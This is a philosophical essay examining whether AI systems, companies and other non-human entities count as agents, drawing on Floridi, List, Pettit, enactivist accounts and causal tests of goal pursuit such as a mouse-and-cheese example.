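Floridi's three criteria for agency are autonomy, adaptability and interactivity, and his own example suggests that even a pendulum can meet them. To an observer who ignores gravity and air resistance, the pendulum swings with nothing driving it, so it appears autonomous. Floridi writes that it becomes adaptive if the observer then takes air resistance into account, and interactive if the observer also records its whistling sound. He uses the example to show that the criteria depend on the level of abstraction, and he doesn't call the pendulum an agent, but nothing in the criteria prevents it from counting as one.

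Figà-Talamanca's counterexample is an octopus's tentacle. About three fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its tentacles, and a severed one keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. When an octopus fetches food, the tentacle's own nerves determine where it bends. Figà-Talamanca argues that the tentacle is interactive, autonomous and adaptive, but that its behaviour makes sense only as part of what the whole octopus is doing. He thinks the same is true of AI systems, whose behaviour makes sense only as part of what the people or organisations using them are doing.

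One reply is that agency comes in degrees. This answers the thermostat example, and probably the pendulum, because any agency they have is too slight to matter. The tentacle remains a problem because it scores rather well on flexible behaviour. Figà-Talamanca objects that the tentacle is the wrong thing to call an agent, however well it performs.

As it stands, that complaint doesn't apply to the benefits office, because the clerk's signature also makes sense only as part of what the office is doing, and he is still an agent. A natural answer is that the clerk has purposes outside the office, such as getting home in time for dinner, while the AI agent has none. If so, the objection depends on whether a system has purposes of its own, which the three criteria don't address.

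The other reply is that the purpose of an inquiry fixes the level of abstraction. Floridi and Sanders insist that their method doesn't allow arbitrary claims, because people can compare levels by how informative they are, how much they explain and how well they fit the evidence. A level that records a pendulum's whistle but leaves out gravity seems to serve no purpose, so we can reject it. The method also doesn't always favour machines. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show differences between computers and human moral agents.

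This works well against the pendulum but less well against Menace, where more than one level serves a sensible purpose. Someone trying to beat Menace needs to study its record over many games, while someone trying to repair it needs to open the boxes. Similarly, a claimant deciding how to word her next letter can only go by how the AI agent has responded so far, but a tribunal that wants to know why it ignored her employer's letter will ask for the code and the stored notes. If the system learns from old claims, it is an agent at the claimant's level but not at the tribunal's, even though the tribunal knows more about it.

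Defenders can answer that people are in the same position. A neuroscientist with a complete map of the clerk's brain might describe everything the clerk learns as a fixed rule for updating synapses. If a complete description ruled out agency, the clerk wouldn't be an agent either. That seems a good reason to reject the claim that opening the boxes turns Menace into a non-agent, and Dennett's account avoids that claim. Someone who has read every line of a chess program can still predict its moves by assuming it wants to save its queen, and often has no quicker way to predict them. An observer's knowledge affects how much they need the intentional stance, but not whether it works.

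A status that changes with the observer's purpose is a further problem for institutions, because the claimant, the clerk and the tribunal all have to deal with the same system under the same rules. On Floridi and Sanders's criteria, a vendor could stop its product from being an agent by publishing the code, so agency in this sense is a poor basis for official recognition. A profile is more useful because the office can look up whichever dimension bears on its decision. For example, the office could require a second clerk to read the full file whenever a system's recommendations usually go through unchanged, and it would not first have to decide whether the system is an agent.

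## Are companies and states agents that are not human?

Companies, courts and states are the best-established candidates for agents that are not individual human beings. People say that Microsoft intends to raise its profits, or that a government wants a border moved. If such statements are literally true, an agent doesn't have to be a human being, and supporters of artificial agency have a precedent much older than computers. (Their status as legal persons doesn't show that they act, since some rivers have it too.)

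To be a candidate for agency, a group must do more than act together. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but nothing settles what the group would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff edge instead. Somebody would have had to think of a new plan, and the others might or might not have joined in. A corporation, a church or a club has established procedures for making new plans, so it can keep pursuing its purposes when circumstances change, roughly as the ambulance dispatcher did when the bridge was closed. It can also do so when its staff change.

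### How individual acts become a company's decision

The philosopher Peter French gave the classic argument for corporate agency in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). As Fourie recounts it, French held that a corporation has an internal decision structure consisting of an organisational chart and decision-making rules. The chart fixes who holds which position and who reports to whom. The rules determine when an act by people in those positions counts as the corporation's decision. Together they turn individuals' intentions and acts into a corporate decision.

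Suppose the board of a furniture company votes to close a factory. One director wants to please the chairman, another hopes to buy the land cheaply, and a third believes the finance department's report that the factory is losing money. Under the company's rules, three raised hands after such a report count as a decision to close the factory because of its losses. On French's view, it is correct to say both that three people raised their hands for different reasons and that the company closed the factory to stop losing money, even though only one of the directors had that reason.

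But companies often don't work the way their organisational charts show. The chairman may have settled the matter privately before the vote. French's argument therefore has to appeal to the rules people actually follow, which may be hard for an outsider to discover. And if the chairman always gets his way, the company may intend little beyond what he intends.

### Why think that a group's beliefs and goals are real?

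French shows how to describe a company as an agent, but the description could still be a figure of speech. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defends the stronger claim that some groups really are agents. He defines an intentional agent as an entity, within some environment, that has at least

- representational states, which encode its "beliefs" about how things are;
- motivational states, which encode its "desires" or "goals", meaning how it would like things to be;
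- a capacity to interact with its environment on the basis of these states, so that it acts in pursuit of its goals in line with its beliefs.

List's example is someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen, and goes there to get it. The furniture company plausibly meets the definition too. Its approved accounts represent the factory as losing money, its business plan sets a profit target, and its staff act on both. A state might have an official assessment of a neighbour's army, a policy of deterring an invasion, and the means to move troops to the border. People inside it may disagree about the policy, but List doesn't think this counts against the state's agency as long as observers still need to treat the state as an agent to explain what it does.

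List bases his case for realism on that need. Physicists cannot explain certain phenomena without gravity, which gives everyone a provisional reason to believe that gravity exists. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational pursuers of profit, and scholars of international relations have modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a strategic game. If they can't make sense of firms and states without crediting them with goals and beliefs, List argues, there is a reason to think that firms and states have them, though it is provisional because the theories may turn out to be wrong. The argument doesn't extend to the pedestrians on a street, since attributing a joint goal to them doesn't help explain their movements.

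List's argument resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but List treats successful prediction only as evidence of agency. In his view, something is an agent because it meets the three conditions.

The argument's claim that explanations need the group's attitudes can be challenged. The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought explanations never need them. He wrote that when people say the industrial working class is determined to resist a law, they mean that all or most industrial workers are. If every statement about a group's beliefs were shorthand of this kind, describing all the members' beliefs would fully describe the group's. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit reply that a group can hold a view that most of its members reject.

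### Three judges and a contract

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, borrows an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and his behaviour would have breached a contract of that sort. The judges vote as follows:

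| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The majority holds that there was a contract and that the defendant breached it, and also that he isn't liable.

If the court counts the votes in the last column, the defendant wins. If it instead votes on each of the first two questions and lets the law determine the rest, he loses, although two of the three judges think he should win.

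If the court wants to be consistent, it can't avoid overruling its members by choosing the first procedure. Only four sets of answers are compatible with the law: yes to both questions and liable, yes to the contract alone and not liable, yes to the breach alone and not liable, or no to both and not liable. The majority's answers aren't among them. For instance, if the court finds the defendant not liable because there was no breach, it contradicts judges B and C on the breach. Any consistent position includes at least one view that two of the three judges reject.

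Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' majority view on every question, or it can keep its views consistent, but it can't guarantee both. He and List have also proved a more general impossibility theorem. Roughly, a group can't in general ensure that its views are rational if its view on each question depends only on what its members think about that question.

In Pettit's most extreme case, no member supports the group's view. Three people own the company they work for, and they must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a device that protects them from electrocution. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the device works, and the loss of pay is bearable. One worker doubts that the danger is serious, another doubts that the device works, and the third can't bear the loss, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has a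 majority of two to one. If the chairperson takes a vote on each condition and derives the decision from the results, the company will give up the pay rise. The chairperson can then truthfully announce that the company intends to do this, even though no member has that intention at that moment.

Few groups vote on premises like this, but Pettit argues that the dilemma also builds up over time. In March, a political party decides by majority vote not to raise taxes. In June it votes to spend more on defence, and in September it must decide whether to spend more on everything else. Some members would pay for defence by cutting other programmes, others would cut defence to pay for those programmes, and the rest would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's view is consistent, but majority votes may still commit the party to more spending of both kinds and no new taxes. A party that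 regularly did this would be ridiculed, so it has to let some of its earlier decisions limit later ones, whatever its members now prefer. Nobody demands the same of the population when an opinion poll finds that majorities want lower taxes and higher spending. For Pettit, this need for consistency is a large part of what makes the party an agent and the population not one.

The next step in the argument, as the philosopher L. J. Moen summarises it, is that if few or none of a group's members hold the judgements on which it acts, those judgements must belong to the group rather than to its members.

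### What courts and boards do in practice

Real courts run into the dilemma. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* cites a search by the legal scholar Matthew Hitt that found 146 instances in US Supreme Court decisions between 1946 and 2010. In a famous one from 1949, five of the nine justices upheld a law that let residents of the District of Columbia sue people from Maryland in federal court. The five split between two opinions with different reasons, neither of which had a majority, so the Court gave no clear explanation of why the law was valid.

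If the Court is an agent with a coherent set of reasons, later judges should attribute some explanation for such a decision to it. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests this with 14 cases in which a majority agreed on one reason for the decision but split over what supported that reason. Later courts cited the shared reason somewhat more favourably than either supporting view. The study concludes that judges attribute the Court's views to a majority of its members and don't treat it as having a mind of its own. However, the differences were small, and the shared reason was cited more favourably than both supporting views in only seven cases.

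The finding is also weaker evidence against List and Pettit than it first appears. Their theory concerns groups that give up some majority view to stay consistent. In the cases scholars have identified, the Supreme Court has instead kept the outcome most justices voted for and left the reasons inconsistent. So it may not be much of an agent in these cases, whatever is true of companies. But Pettit also predicts that groups with a common purpose will be under enormous pressure to make their views consistent, and the Court has tolerated inconsistency for decades. It seems an institution can be powerful and long-lasting without the unity he expects.

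*Accounting for groups* reports a similar finding about a powerful international regulatory board. The board's judgements broke every condition that List and Pettit assume, and its members' individual behaviour straightforwardly explained how. So a group that looks like an agent from outside may be reducible to its members. This is a good reason to examine groups one at a time, but it doesn't show that every group is like the board.

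### Do only the members act?

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez rejects corporate agency more generally. He argued in 1983 that an act originates with whoever performs it by moving a body they directly control, and a company has no body. When the furniture company closes its factory, a manager signs the letters and a guard locks the gate. Velasquez accepts that the company's rules shape what the manager and guard do, but he holds that the acts originate with them.

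He later added a distinction, which Fourie also recounts, between intrinsic and "as-if" intentionality. Beliefs and intentions literally exist in a person's conscious mind. A company has them only as if it were a person, either because people describe it by analogy with a human being or because someone, such as a legislature, declares that others must treat it that way. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), Velasquez also traces a core argument for separate corporate agents to a mistake about wholes and parts. If four people carry a piano that none of them could lift alone, it does not follow that there is a fifth carrier.

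Realists can reply that the worker-owned company differs from the four people carrying the piano. All four want the piano upstairs, so their individual aims explain why it gets there. But none of the workers wants the pay sacrifice, so someone who knew only their opinions about it would predict the wrong decision. List adds that even if a company's actions consist of things its members do, those actions need not be the members' own. For example, a clerk in the furniture company may post the closure letters without knowing what is in them.

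The philosopher Kirk Ludwig has a good answer for the individualists. Each worker opposes the sacrifice but also intends to go along with whatever the agreed procedure produces. Once these conditional intentions are included, the workers' attitudes and the voting rule explain everything that happens. Pettit accepts part of this. He says that a group's judgements can't vary unless something varies among its members, and he denies that there is any collective consciousness separate from them.

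So the dispute is largely about explanation, and size probably matters. When three workers decide by a show of hands, it is easy to explain the result without attributing an intention to the company. But an analyst can predict that an airline will match a rival's lower fares without knowing who sets its prices, and the prediction may still hold after everyone in the pricing department has left. Most of the airline's employees have intentions about their own tasks, such as cleaning the cabin by six o'clock. To explain the fares from thousands of such intentions, the analyst would have to work out how the organisation combines them, and would probably end up describing what the airline is trying to achieve. This seems to be the best argument for realism about large organisations, and it is stronger than the dilemma alone.

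Pettit argues that if something works like an intentional subject, there is no good reason to deny that it is one. He notes that few philosophers now think intentions require some special mental material, since there is nothing inherently mental about brain tissue either. This doesn't answer Velasquez's point about consciousness, because one can accept that intentions need no special material and still insist that they require a conscious mind. Pettit doesn't claim that companies have conscious minds. He calls them persons "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety", without perception, memory or sentience of their own. He and Velasquez could therefore agree about everything that happens inside a company and still disagree about whether it literally intends anything.

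### From companies to AI systems

List thinks his definition covers sophisticated AI systems as well as companies. He suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, with people in place of electronic hardware. A company carries out its procedures through its staff, much as a computer carries out a program through its chips. If agency depends on how a system is organised, it shouldn't matter whether the system uses people, chips or living cells.

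A simple machine can also meet Pettit's standard for an agent. He describes a robot that scans a table for bottles and glasses lying on their sides and stands them up, adjusting its movements to the size, shape and distance of each one. The robot may misjudge a position in poor light or knock a glass to the floor, but it still counts as an agent if it is reliable under normal conditions.

An obvious objection is that a company, unlike an AI system, runs on human minds. When the furniture company concludes that its factory is losing money, somebody has read the accounts and understands what that means. If companies get their agency from the people inside them, they are not a precedent for AI systems, which have no people inside them.

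Pettit's account partly supports this objection. He holds that human beings form a group agent only by knowingly playing their parts in it, though they may do so unwillingly, like someone who takes a factory job because the alternative is starvation. Ants and bees don't need to play their parts knowingly, yet he still compares a colony's pursuit of its goals to that of a single animal. So the requirement seems to apply to human groups, not to agents in general. But Pettit also relies on the members to explain what a group's judgements are about. Some philosophers think an internal state has a definite content only if natural selection or training gave it one. Pettit replies that a group's judgements get their content from the words its members use.

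An AI system has no members whose words it can use. Defenders of AI agency could reply that developers train such systems, which may satisfy the philosophers Pettit was answering. They could also say that the system's words get their meaning from the people who write and read them, but then the system would still depend on the minds of people outside it.

List acknowledges in a footnote that human beings make up a group agent, whereas they typically only design an AI system and put it into operation. He thinks this makes an AI system more separate from people than a company is. A company's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes, so he and Pettit needed their theorem to show that the company's attitudes don't simply reduce to those of its members. An AI system's states aren't composed of anyone's attitudes, so List sees no similar reduction to rule out. He compares its designers to parents,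 who help shape their children but don't perform their adult children's actions.

The comparison with parents works only if the system is already an agent. A thermostat's states aren't composed of anyone's attitudes either, and it is separate from its manufacturer, but that doesn't make it an agent. List can say that sophisticated AI systems meet his three conditions and that most thermostats don't, or hardly do. That may be right, but then the evidence has to come from the AI systems themselves. If realists are right about companies, an agent need not be a single human being, though every agent of this kind might still need human beings somewhere inside it. The parallel can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Fourie cites Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, who deny that robots or collectives are moral agents.

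The benefits office is itself plausibly a group agent, with purposes that outlast any particular manager and procedures that turn a clerk's signature into an official refusal. The AI agent is now part of those procedures, roughly as the finance department's report was part of the furniture company's. If the office keeps closing claims within fourteen days despite staff shortages and broken email, the goal may be the office's, and its persistence wouldn't show that the AI agent pursues anything.

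Suppose the city also has a panel of three people who hear appeals, and replaces them one at a time with programs that read the same files and vote under the same rules. After the first replacement, most people would probably still call its decisions the panel's. After the third, List could say that the panel is still an agent if it continues to meet his conditions. Someone who thinks that its agency came from its human members would say that it is no longer an agent, though they might struggle to say which replacement made the difference. Looking at ordinary companies can't settle this disagreement, because they all have human members.

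## Does agency need life, consciousness or purposes of one's own?

Anyone who thinks the appeals panel stops being an agent once programs have replaced all its members has to say which necessary property it has lost. Critics of AI agency usually name a property other than being human, and animals often have it too. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, holds that AI systems lack intentions of their own and never decide anything consciously, but a crow that bends a wire to hook food may well have its own intentions and make conscious decisions. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have even the most basic kind of agency, but they grant it to bacteria.

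Life, consciousness and purposes of one's own are the usual proposed requirements for agency. Each needs its own argument because they don't always go together. A bacterium, for example, is alive but probably not conscious.

### Keeping oneself going

The argument from life comes mainly from the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that explains minds by how living bodies maintain themselves and deal with their surroundings. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde compared definitions of an agent from robotics, biology and software engineering. The definitions shared the idea that an agent is a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to a goal or norm. The paper turned this idea into three conditions for agency.

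- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them, but a cell builds its own membrane.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is a source of activity, and does not merely undergo what its surroundings do to it.
- Normativity: the system acts by some standard of its own, so that it can fail. A planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature.

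The individuality condition conflicts with Floridi and Sanders's method, which lets an observer's choice of variables settle whether Menace is an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an observer has to draw an agent's boundary, then somebody must draw the observer's boundary too, and so on without end.

Asymmetry is harder to pin down than it looks. One might say that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. One might instead check whose changes come first. But a woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who slips off it fall in almost the same way, and only a split second separates the action from the accident. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look at who changes the conditions of the interaction:

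- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

Here S is the state of the system, E the state of its environment, and Q the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. The third holds only for some period T, during which the system's own state changes some of the conditions. The diver's leg muscles take her from standing on rock to falling freely, and gravity then pulls her down.

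A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism produces the chemicals and the membrane it is made of. This also determines what is good or bad for it, since sugar keeps the process going and some poisons break the membrane down. Finally, the bacterium changes how often its flagella, the threads it swims with, reverse their rotation, so that it tends to end up where there is more sugar. To do this, it registers only whether the concentration is rising or falling.

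*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the same conditions to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and most AI agents. The last row below gives its conclusion, and the other rows are test cases from Barandiaran and colleagues.

| Case | Marks itself off? | Source of the activity? | Norm of its own? | Does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
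| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large language model | No | Partly | No | No |

A language model doesn't produce or maintain itself. People and outside machinery keep it running, and it isn't clear what counts as the model. It could be the text passing through, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. The model also has no norm of its own, because training adjusts it to reduce a measure of error that its developers chose, and nothing it does later puts its existence at risk. Some models come closer to meeting the asymmetry condition. A bare model only reacts to a prompt, but one with memory, tools and a written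 plan partly sets the conditions for its own next steps.

Some of the supporting evidence is dated. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model never notices its mistakes unless someone prompts it to, but they also describe newer "reasoning" models with built-in self-checking. Better performance would still not satisfy the other two conditions, since the AI agent in the benefits office could handle every claim perfectly and have nothing at stake.

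The ambulance dispatcher's own survival isn't at stake either when she sends a second crew, which raises the question of whether an agent must have something to lose. Enactivists answer that norms needn't be biological. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a mesh of habits that keeps itself going through action, so someone who thinks of herself as a good dispatcher can fail by that standard. For the same reason, Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. On their view, anything organised in the relevant way would be an agent, and that might include a machine.

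Imagine two copies of the benefits system that write identical letters to the café worker. One runs on an ordinary server. The other repairs and replaces its own parts, and gets electricity only by closing claims. On the enactive account, the second copy is a much stronger candidate for agency because missing a deadline could be bad for it. That does seem to be a real difference, but it doesn't explain why either copy recorded the payslips as missing, so an investigator looking for what went wrong could ignore it.

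### Real intentions

The standard account instead ties agency to the reasons for which a being acts. Anscombe identified intentional actions as those about which we can ask "Why?" and expect a reason in reply. Davidson added that the reason must also cause the action. If the clerk had several reasons to sign the refusal, he acted on the one that caused him to sign.

Neither of them made consciousness part of this definition, so the question for AI is whether a machine can have beliefs, desires and intentions. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi thinks current language models have none of these. At the symposium Facal describes, she argued that the models are statistical systems that reproduce patterns in text, and that behaving like an agent doesn't show that a system has what makes agency possible.

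A distinction associated with the philosopher John Searle, between intrinsic and derived intentionality, makes this objection more precise. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something. A shopping list has derived intentionality, because it is about milk only if someone wrote it to mean that. The shopper's thought about milk is intrinsically intentional, since it needs no reader to give it a meaning. Barandiaran and Almendros place language models two or three steps away from intrinsic intentionality. Writers give meaning to texts, the model takes its meaning from the texts it trained on, and the plans it writes for itself take theirs from the model. If so, the AI agent's note "payslips missing" is about payslips only in the way that a shopping list is about milk.

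Searle supported the distinction with his Chinese room thought experiment. He imagined sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols, without understanding a word. He argued that a computer running a program understands no more than he would.

Functionalists reply that a state counts as a belief because of what it does. A person reads that it will rain, knows that umbrellas keep people dry, and takes one. On this view, a system's internal states are beliefs if they respond to evidence and combine with its goals to produce behaviour in this way, whatever the system is made of. A language model's never having felt rain doesn't rule this out, because someone who takes an umbrella after reading the forecast hasn't felt that day's rain either. The man in the Chinese room is only one component of the system, and no single neuron understands Chinese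 either. Barandiaran and Almendros, who are not functionalists, add a reason for caution about the scenario, estimating that a person would need about 500 million years of full-time work to do by hand what GPT-3 does to summarise a short essay. People's intuitions about a man with a rulebook may not be reliable at that scale.

This seems a good answer to the complaint that language models are "just statistics", since a description of the brain as cells exchanging chemicals doesn't mention beliefs either. But the answer shows only that a machine could have beliefs. Functionalists who think a particular machine has them still need to find states in it that play the role of beliefs, and printing "I want to help" doesn't show that a chatbot has such states.

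Rehak goes further than the evidence in the other direction, writing that AI systems contain no internal representation of their situation. Barandiaran and Almendros cite several studies suggesting that language models do contain approximate models of the world. Rehak also objects that AI systems behave deterministically, apart from randomness that developers build in. If determinism ruled out agency, whether the clerk acts would depend on the physics of his brain, but few people would wait for that physics to be settled before saying that he acts.

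### Does acting take consciousness?

Rehak's definition of agency includes "a moment of conscious decision", but people often act without one. A driver brakes for a child before thinking about it, and a typist doesn't decide on each letter. A defender of the definition could say that these acts are still part of a conscious life. That is more plausible, but it makes consciousness a background condition and doesn't explain what it contributes to the braking.

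Formosa and colleagues think that basic agency doesn't require consciousness. A bacterium steers towards food, presumably without awareness, and they conclude that a future AI system might also have basic agency without being conscious. They argue that present systems lack it because they are too rigid, optimising objectives fixed in advance and failing to adapt to new contexts. This is a claim about behaviour, so further testing could overturn it.

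The hardest case for both sides is what philosophers call a zombie, a being that does everything a person does but has no experiences. Patricia Gautrin, who studies AI ethics, raised it at the symposium. If agency requires experience, then a zombie clerk who reads the file, notices the employer's letter and corrects the recommendation has done nothing. That is hard to accept, at least for anyone who cares about what happens to the claim. On the other hand, someone who says that the zombie acts has to accept that action needs no inner point of view, which many people find just as odd. (Consciousness may matter more for whether anyone can fittingly blame the clerk, which is a separate question.)

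### Whose purposes are they?

A critic can grant that an AI system pursues goals but object that the goals belong to someone else. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, illustrates this with an app that monitors its users' mental health. When information about a user is unclear, the app overestimates her risk of self-harm and advises her to get help. It has this bias because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help, and the workings of the software alone can't explain it. The app may set goals of its own, such as getting the user to call a particular helpline, but these serve the purpose that the designers gave it.

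Popa thinks the same would be true of artificial organisms that could reproduce. If scientists made them fertile because that was cheaper than building each generation from scratch, the research project would explain why the offspring exist. An animal's goals, by contrast, come from nature and nurture, not from a designer.

Popa holds that AI systems can have a minimal kind of agency, while adult humans have a more advanced kind because they pursue their own goals. Popa takes the definition of minimal agency from Barandiaran and colleagues, although Barandiaran himself denies that language models meet it. They reach different conclusions because Popa uses the opening description, which only requires a system to act according to some goal or norm. Barandiaran and colleagues go on to require that the system generate the norm itself or make it its own. Popa and Barandiaran agree that people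 supply an AI system's goals, but disagree about whether a supplied goal is enough for minimal agency.

Bryson (2026) takes a more practical approach in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, the abstract of a keynote talk. She recalls that the computer scientist Pattie Maes argued decades ago for using the word "agents" for both animals and their artificial counterparts, "animats", so that researchers could discuss the problems they share. Now, Bryson writes, people who have built such systems can only "gape in horror" as users give passwords and credit cards to software that nobody has validated. She treats agency, moral agency and legal agency as separate categories. On that approach, calling a program an agent doesn't mean that people should trust it.

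The obvious reply to the argument from dependent goals is that human goals also come from outside. The clerk wants his dinner because humans evolved to feel hunger, and he wants to do his job properly because his parents brought him up that way. If an outside source disqualifies a goal, hardly anyone has goals of their own. At the symposium, the philosopher Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, whom biology and socialisation also shape.

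Popa can answer that designers, unlike evolution, deliberately give a system its goals. But a goal that somebody else deliberately instilled doesn't appear to prevent agency. Breeders, who are something like designers, spent generations selecting dogs that would herd, and they did it for farmers' purposes, not the dogs'. A sheepdog that heads off a stray ewe still seems to be acting.

Formosa and colleagues draw a different contrast between people and current AI systems. Mature people can examine and change the values they grew up with, but training imposes values on these systems that they can't critically revise. Formosa and colleagues therefore compare the systems to people formed by oppressive socialisation. The comparison is useful, but a woman raised to obey her husband still acts when she obeys him, and a sheepdog acts even though it can't revise its values. The woman lacks autonomy,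 in the sense of governing her own life, and Formosa and colleagues themselves use the comparison to make a point about autonomy.

Barandiaran and colleagues accept that social norms begin outside the individual, but they argue that the individual must take them on and be affected in some way by succeeding or failing to meet them. The dog that loses the ewe may be frustrated, and the clerk who refuses a valid claim may be ashamed or lose his job. If the AI agent misses the fourteen-day limit, it goes on to the next file. The office might use the failure to retrain it, but then the office decides what counts as failing. This is probably the best version of the argument from purposes, but it now depends on whether anything matters to the system rather than on where its goals come from. That leads back to self-maintenance, or to consciousness if the shame is what counts.

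### Comparing capacities

The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton try to compare humans and machines without first settling any of this. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, they list seven capacities that work together in an agent:

- to represent its surroundings, its own state and what it could do
- to have goals and direct its resources towards them
- to estimate how valuable each possible behaviour would be
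- to choose a behaviour and begin it
- to plan sequences of actions and monitor them
- to learn when results differ from what it expected
- to do all this more or less without outside control.

More sophisticated agents also have capacities such as self-reflection, emotion and self-regulation by norms. A sponge larva has few of the capacities on the list. It can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts up when the floor is dusty also has few of them. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that both are agents, as long as people remember how limited the two are, because their movements make sense as ways of getting something done. A grain of sand might follow the same path as the larva, but only because the current carried it.

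Chai and Railton agree with the critics that people mostly supply the goals of today's AI systems. The systems then form their own sub-goals and plans. But Chai and Railton don't think agency requires this arrangement, and they point out that animals and humans also change their final goals, which makes them more flexible. The game-playing program AlphaZero shows how far a system can get with a fixed goal. It didn't choose the goal of winning, but it became independent in how it played: it learned chess by playing against itself, found moves that no human had taught it, and played better as its developers removed human input.

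Chai and Railton also find differences between humans and AI systems that a list of problem-solving skills would leave out. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who got on with others. AI systems have no such history, although they learn from what humans wrote. A system could therefore match the clerk at planning without sharing his reluctance to harm a claimant. Chai and Railton see little reason to think current systems have experiences, and they leave open whether an artificial agent would need consciousness or emotion to solve as wide a range of problems as people can.

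An enactive critic will object that none of the seven capacities involves having anything at stake. The critic will distinguish the larva, which dies if it settles in the wrong place, from the vacuum cleaner, which has nothing at stake. Chai and Railton can reply that the two belong together for their purpose, which is to understand how systems solve problems. Both positions seem right, which suggests that the two sides don't disagree about larvae or vacuum cleaners.

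### Facts and words

Some of these disputes are about facts. Researchers who study a language model's internal workings can investigate whether it contains representations of its situation that guide what it does. Experiments can test whether it keeps pursuing a goal when circumstances change, and engineers could find out whether a machine can maintain itself as a cell does. Whether an AI system has experiences is presumably a matter of fact too, but nobody has a test that both sides accept.

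Other disagreements are mostly about the word "agency". Barandiaran and Popa could agree on what a language model does, how it works and who gave it its goals, and still disagree about whether it has minimal agency. Floridi describes such systems as agency without intelligence, while Barandiaran, at the symposium, suggested calling them intelligence without agency. Much of the difference arises because Floridi doesn't require an agent to maintain itself or have norms of its own.

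The dispute over intrinsic intentionality fits neither group. Searle and the functionalists could have a complete record of a system's workings and still disagree over whether its states are really about anything, because they have different theories of what meaning is, not merely different uses of the word "about".

Some uses of the word "agent" still suit a given purpose better than others. Someone asking whether switching off the benefits system could be bad for the system itself has reason to keep the word for things that have something at stake. A claimant who has to deal with the system will find a profile of its capacities more useful.

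## How can goal pursuit be tested, and do current AI systems show it?

Researchers can test whether a system keeps pursuing an outcome when circumstances change, because this is a question of fact. The road hump failed an informal version of the test and the ambulance dispatcher passed it. Computer scientists have since proposed more exact versions. One changes what a system's actions lead to and checks whether its behaviour adapts. Another measures how much attributing a goal to a system helps predict what it does. The two tests give different results for thermostats, and the reason matters for interpreting experiments on language models.

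### Changing what an action leads to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions began to have different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers had become less sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe would not grow if someone fitted a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent.

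Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It heads left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it was heading only 75% of the time and slides the other way otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The causal graph is short:

direction chosen → square reached → cheese or no cheese

One kind of experiment would interfere with a single event, for example by picking the mouse up and putting it down on the left. The interventions that matter here instead change how one event leads to the next, and they give the mouse a chance to find out, for instance over many trials. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are then as follows:

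| What the experimenter sets | Heading right | Heading left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ice, cheese usually on the right | 70% | 30% | Right |
| Usual ice, cheese usually on the left | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Ice that usually reverses the mouse, cheese usually on the right | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Both changes together | 70% | 30% | Right |

The 70% in the top row is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, because the mouse also gets the cheese when it slides the wrong way and the cheese happens to be there. A mouse that is trying to get the cheese should switch direction when the experimenter makes either change, and switch back when the experimenter makes both. A mouse that always runs right does just as well in the top and bottom rows, so only the middle rows show that it isn't adapting.

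The same method can distinguish the goals a system pursues for their own sake from those it pursues as a means. Suppose the experimenter now hands out cheese with the same probability wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

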